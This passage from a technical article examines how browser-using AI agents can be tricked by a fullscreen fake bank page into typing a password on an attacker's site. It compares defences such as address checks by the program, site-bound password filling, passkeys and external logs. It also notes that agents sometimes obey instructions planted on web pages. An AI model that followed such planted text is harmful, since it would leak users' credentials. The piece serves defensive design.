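This defence slightly inconveniences legitimate sites, because many companies handle logins on a separate domain and the program would not type there until someone added that domain to the list. Developers also have to protect the interface they use for the check, since another program with access to it could control the browser, as the TWINLOOT malware did with Edge.

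Browser support varies. whimboo, in *[meta] Support "browser.getClientWindows" command*, reported that Firefox's version should be complete. The request for Safari's engine, from Moura (2025), in *[WebDriver][BiDi] Implement the browser.getClientWindows command*, was still marked as new.

### Different definitions of fullscreen

Chrome's command for reading the window state, `Browser.getWindowForTarget`, can return a different state from the command in the W3C draft. Under the draft, a window counts as fullscreen only if a visible page has a fullscreen element. Pressing F11 or starting the browser in kiosk mode doesn't create one, so the W3C command would return "normal" or "maximized" even though the address bar is missing.

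In a 2017 version of Chromium's code, Chrome's command instead checks whether the browser window itself is fullscreen, which should include browser fullscreen and probably kiosk mode. Another command, `Browser.getBrowserCommandLine`, lists the options used to start the browser, including `--kiosk`, but only if the browser was started with `--enable-automation`.

A developer might prefer to run a script in the page that reads `document.fullscreenElement`, as Tang's test did. The result is weaker evidence, because a hostile page can override that property so it always reports no fullscreen element. Some automation tools avoid this by running their scripts in a separate environment that the page can't alter. Even then, the property doesn't show whether the browser is in browser fullscreen or kiosk mode.

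Both interfaces also let the program take a page out of fullscreen without pressing a key. In Chrome, it can set the window state to "normal" with `Browser.setWindowBounds`. The W3C equivalent, `browser.setClientWindowState`, makes every page in the window leave fullscreen, even if a page is using keyboard lock. The program could do this before each desktop capture so that the agent always sees the real address bar. It would have to keep doing so because the page can return to fullscreen at the next click, and this would also keep forcing legitimate videos and games out of fullscreen.

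### Keeping the password away from the model

When the password is in the agent's instructions, as Anthropic advises, the model chooses where to type it based on what it sees. A password manager instead stores each password with the site it belongs to, and offers it only if that site matches the browser's record of the current address. It would not offer the bank's password on `statements.example`, even if the picture on the page looked convincing.

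This protection doesn't rely on the agent's memory. It also works against SquareX's attack, because the victim's own browser is still on the attacker's site. The page might not even contain a password field for the password manager to fill.

The protection disappears if the model has another copy of the password, because it might treat the missing suggestion as a fault and type the password itself. An agent that can copy the password from the password manager could make the same mistake. The developer should therefore give the model an action such as "fill in the bank password" and let the program supply the password after checking the address.

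Some password managers match the whole registered domain instead of the exact origin, so a hostile page elsewhere on the bank's domain could still receive the password. Password managers can also mishandle unusual login forms, and a bank that uses several domains may need several entries. They don't protect against malware such as StealC that reads their stored passwords.

Passkeys avoid typed passwords. The user's device proves to one particular site that it holds a secret key, without sending the key. The web-platform-tests tool can create a virtual device, add credentials to it and mark the user as verified, so software can log in without a physical key. That feature is for testing, and an agent that used it for real accounts would need somewhere safe to store the secret keys.

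The user can also sign in before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* explains that Claude in Chrome works with the accounts the user has already signed in to. The browser sends the bank's sign-in cookies only to the bank's own site, so the fake bank doesn't receive them. The agent can then always stop when a page asks for the bank password. This will sometimes interrupt a legitimate task, because banks sign people out after a while.

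A signed-in agent can do more harm if a page misleads it in some other way. Anthropic strongly advises against using its built-in browser or Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, so a user who follows this advice would download the bank statement without the agent.

### Keeping a log outside the model

The program can also record the address and window state after every action and give the latest entries to the model as text. In the bank example, part of the log might look like this:

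| Time | Action | Window state | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the click | Page loads | Normal | `statements.example` |
| 10 seconds after it | Screenshot | Fullscreen | `statements.example` |
| 100 seconds after it | Screenshot | Fullscreen | `statements.example` |

The log replaces the agent's lost memory. It shows that the window became fullscreen after the agent clicked "Log in", and that the agent never reached the bank's site. A few lines of text take up much less of the model's input than a screenshot. The program itself should keep the log and add it back after any summary, since the summary might leave it out.

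The W3C draft's page events notify software when a page moves to a new address, but not when it goes fullscreen. Chrome's Browser commands have events only for downloads. The program therefore has to check the window state after each action and may miss a short period of fullscreen. This matters little for protecting the password, which depends on the window state and address at the moment of typing.

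A log works only if the model reads it and draws the right conclusion, so refusing to type on the wrong site is safer than just recording the site. The log is also a history of the user's browsing that someone has to protect.

Anthropic's browser products also have checks outside the screenshots. They ask for permission before Claude acts on a new site, block some high-risk sites and run safety checks on every action. In the example, the user might see a permission request for `statements.example` before the agent clicked "Log in". This would give them one chance to notice the wrong name, but it wouldn't help if they approved the site without thinking.

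### Can an agent be more careful than a person?

An agent can check the address before entering every password without getting tired or bored, which is a clear advantage over people. People often overlook the browser's guidance. In April 2026, Willee recalled missing the notice when fullscreen was new, not knowing that Escape would end it, and repeatedly getting stuck and hitting keys for a couple of weeks. An agent with a written procedure wouldn't need to discover the exit key by accident.

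Having no memory of the earlier screen can even help an agent. A person who believes they opened their bank's site may not check the address again, while an agent without that memory could treat every password form as unfamiliar. If it always gets the address from the browser, it may be safer than a person who remembers everything but doesn't usually check.

This argument is convincing when the program performs the check, but less so when the model has to decide to do it. Claude doesn't always check the results of its actions, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a web page that conflict with the user's. A fake bank page could display a message saying that the browser has already verified the address. Anthropic scans screenshots for hostile instructions, but the scan might not flag a false address bar, because it contains no instruction. A program that compares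 two origins doesn't read the page's text, so a message there can't make it skip the check.

The table gives the result for each defence at the tenth step of the bank example, for agents that use desktop captures. "Measured" means someone tested the behaviour, "documented" means it comes from a specification, code or a maker's description, and "inferred" means it follows from those but no one has tested it directly.

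| Defence | Keeps every screenshot | Keeps the last three | Keeps only the current one | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required click | No | No | No | Automated clicks documented as user activation; failure inferred |
| Entry notice | Yes, if captured and understood | No | No | Display time documented; result inferred |
| Comparing old and new addresses | Yes, if the model notices | No | No | Inferred |
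| Tapping Escape | Only without keyboard lock | Only without keyboard lock | Only without keyboard lock | Key handling documented; false exit inferred |
| Holding Escape on the desktop | Usually | Usually | Usually, but can't notice a failed press | Chrome's hold time documented; result inferred |
| Sending Escape through Chrome's debugging interface | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | One failed tap measured in 2020; current result inferred |
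| Turning fullscreen off | Yes, if it covers pages | Yes, if it covers pages | Yes, if it covers pages | Policy documented; effect on the fake inferred |
| Program checks the address before typing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commands documented; result inferred |
| Password filled only on the matching site | Yes, if the model has no copy | Yes, if the model has no copy | Yes, if the model has no copy | Inferred |
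| Log kept by the program | Yes, if the model uses it | Yes, if the model uses it | Yes, if the model uses it | Commands documented; result inferred |
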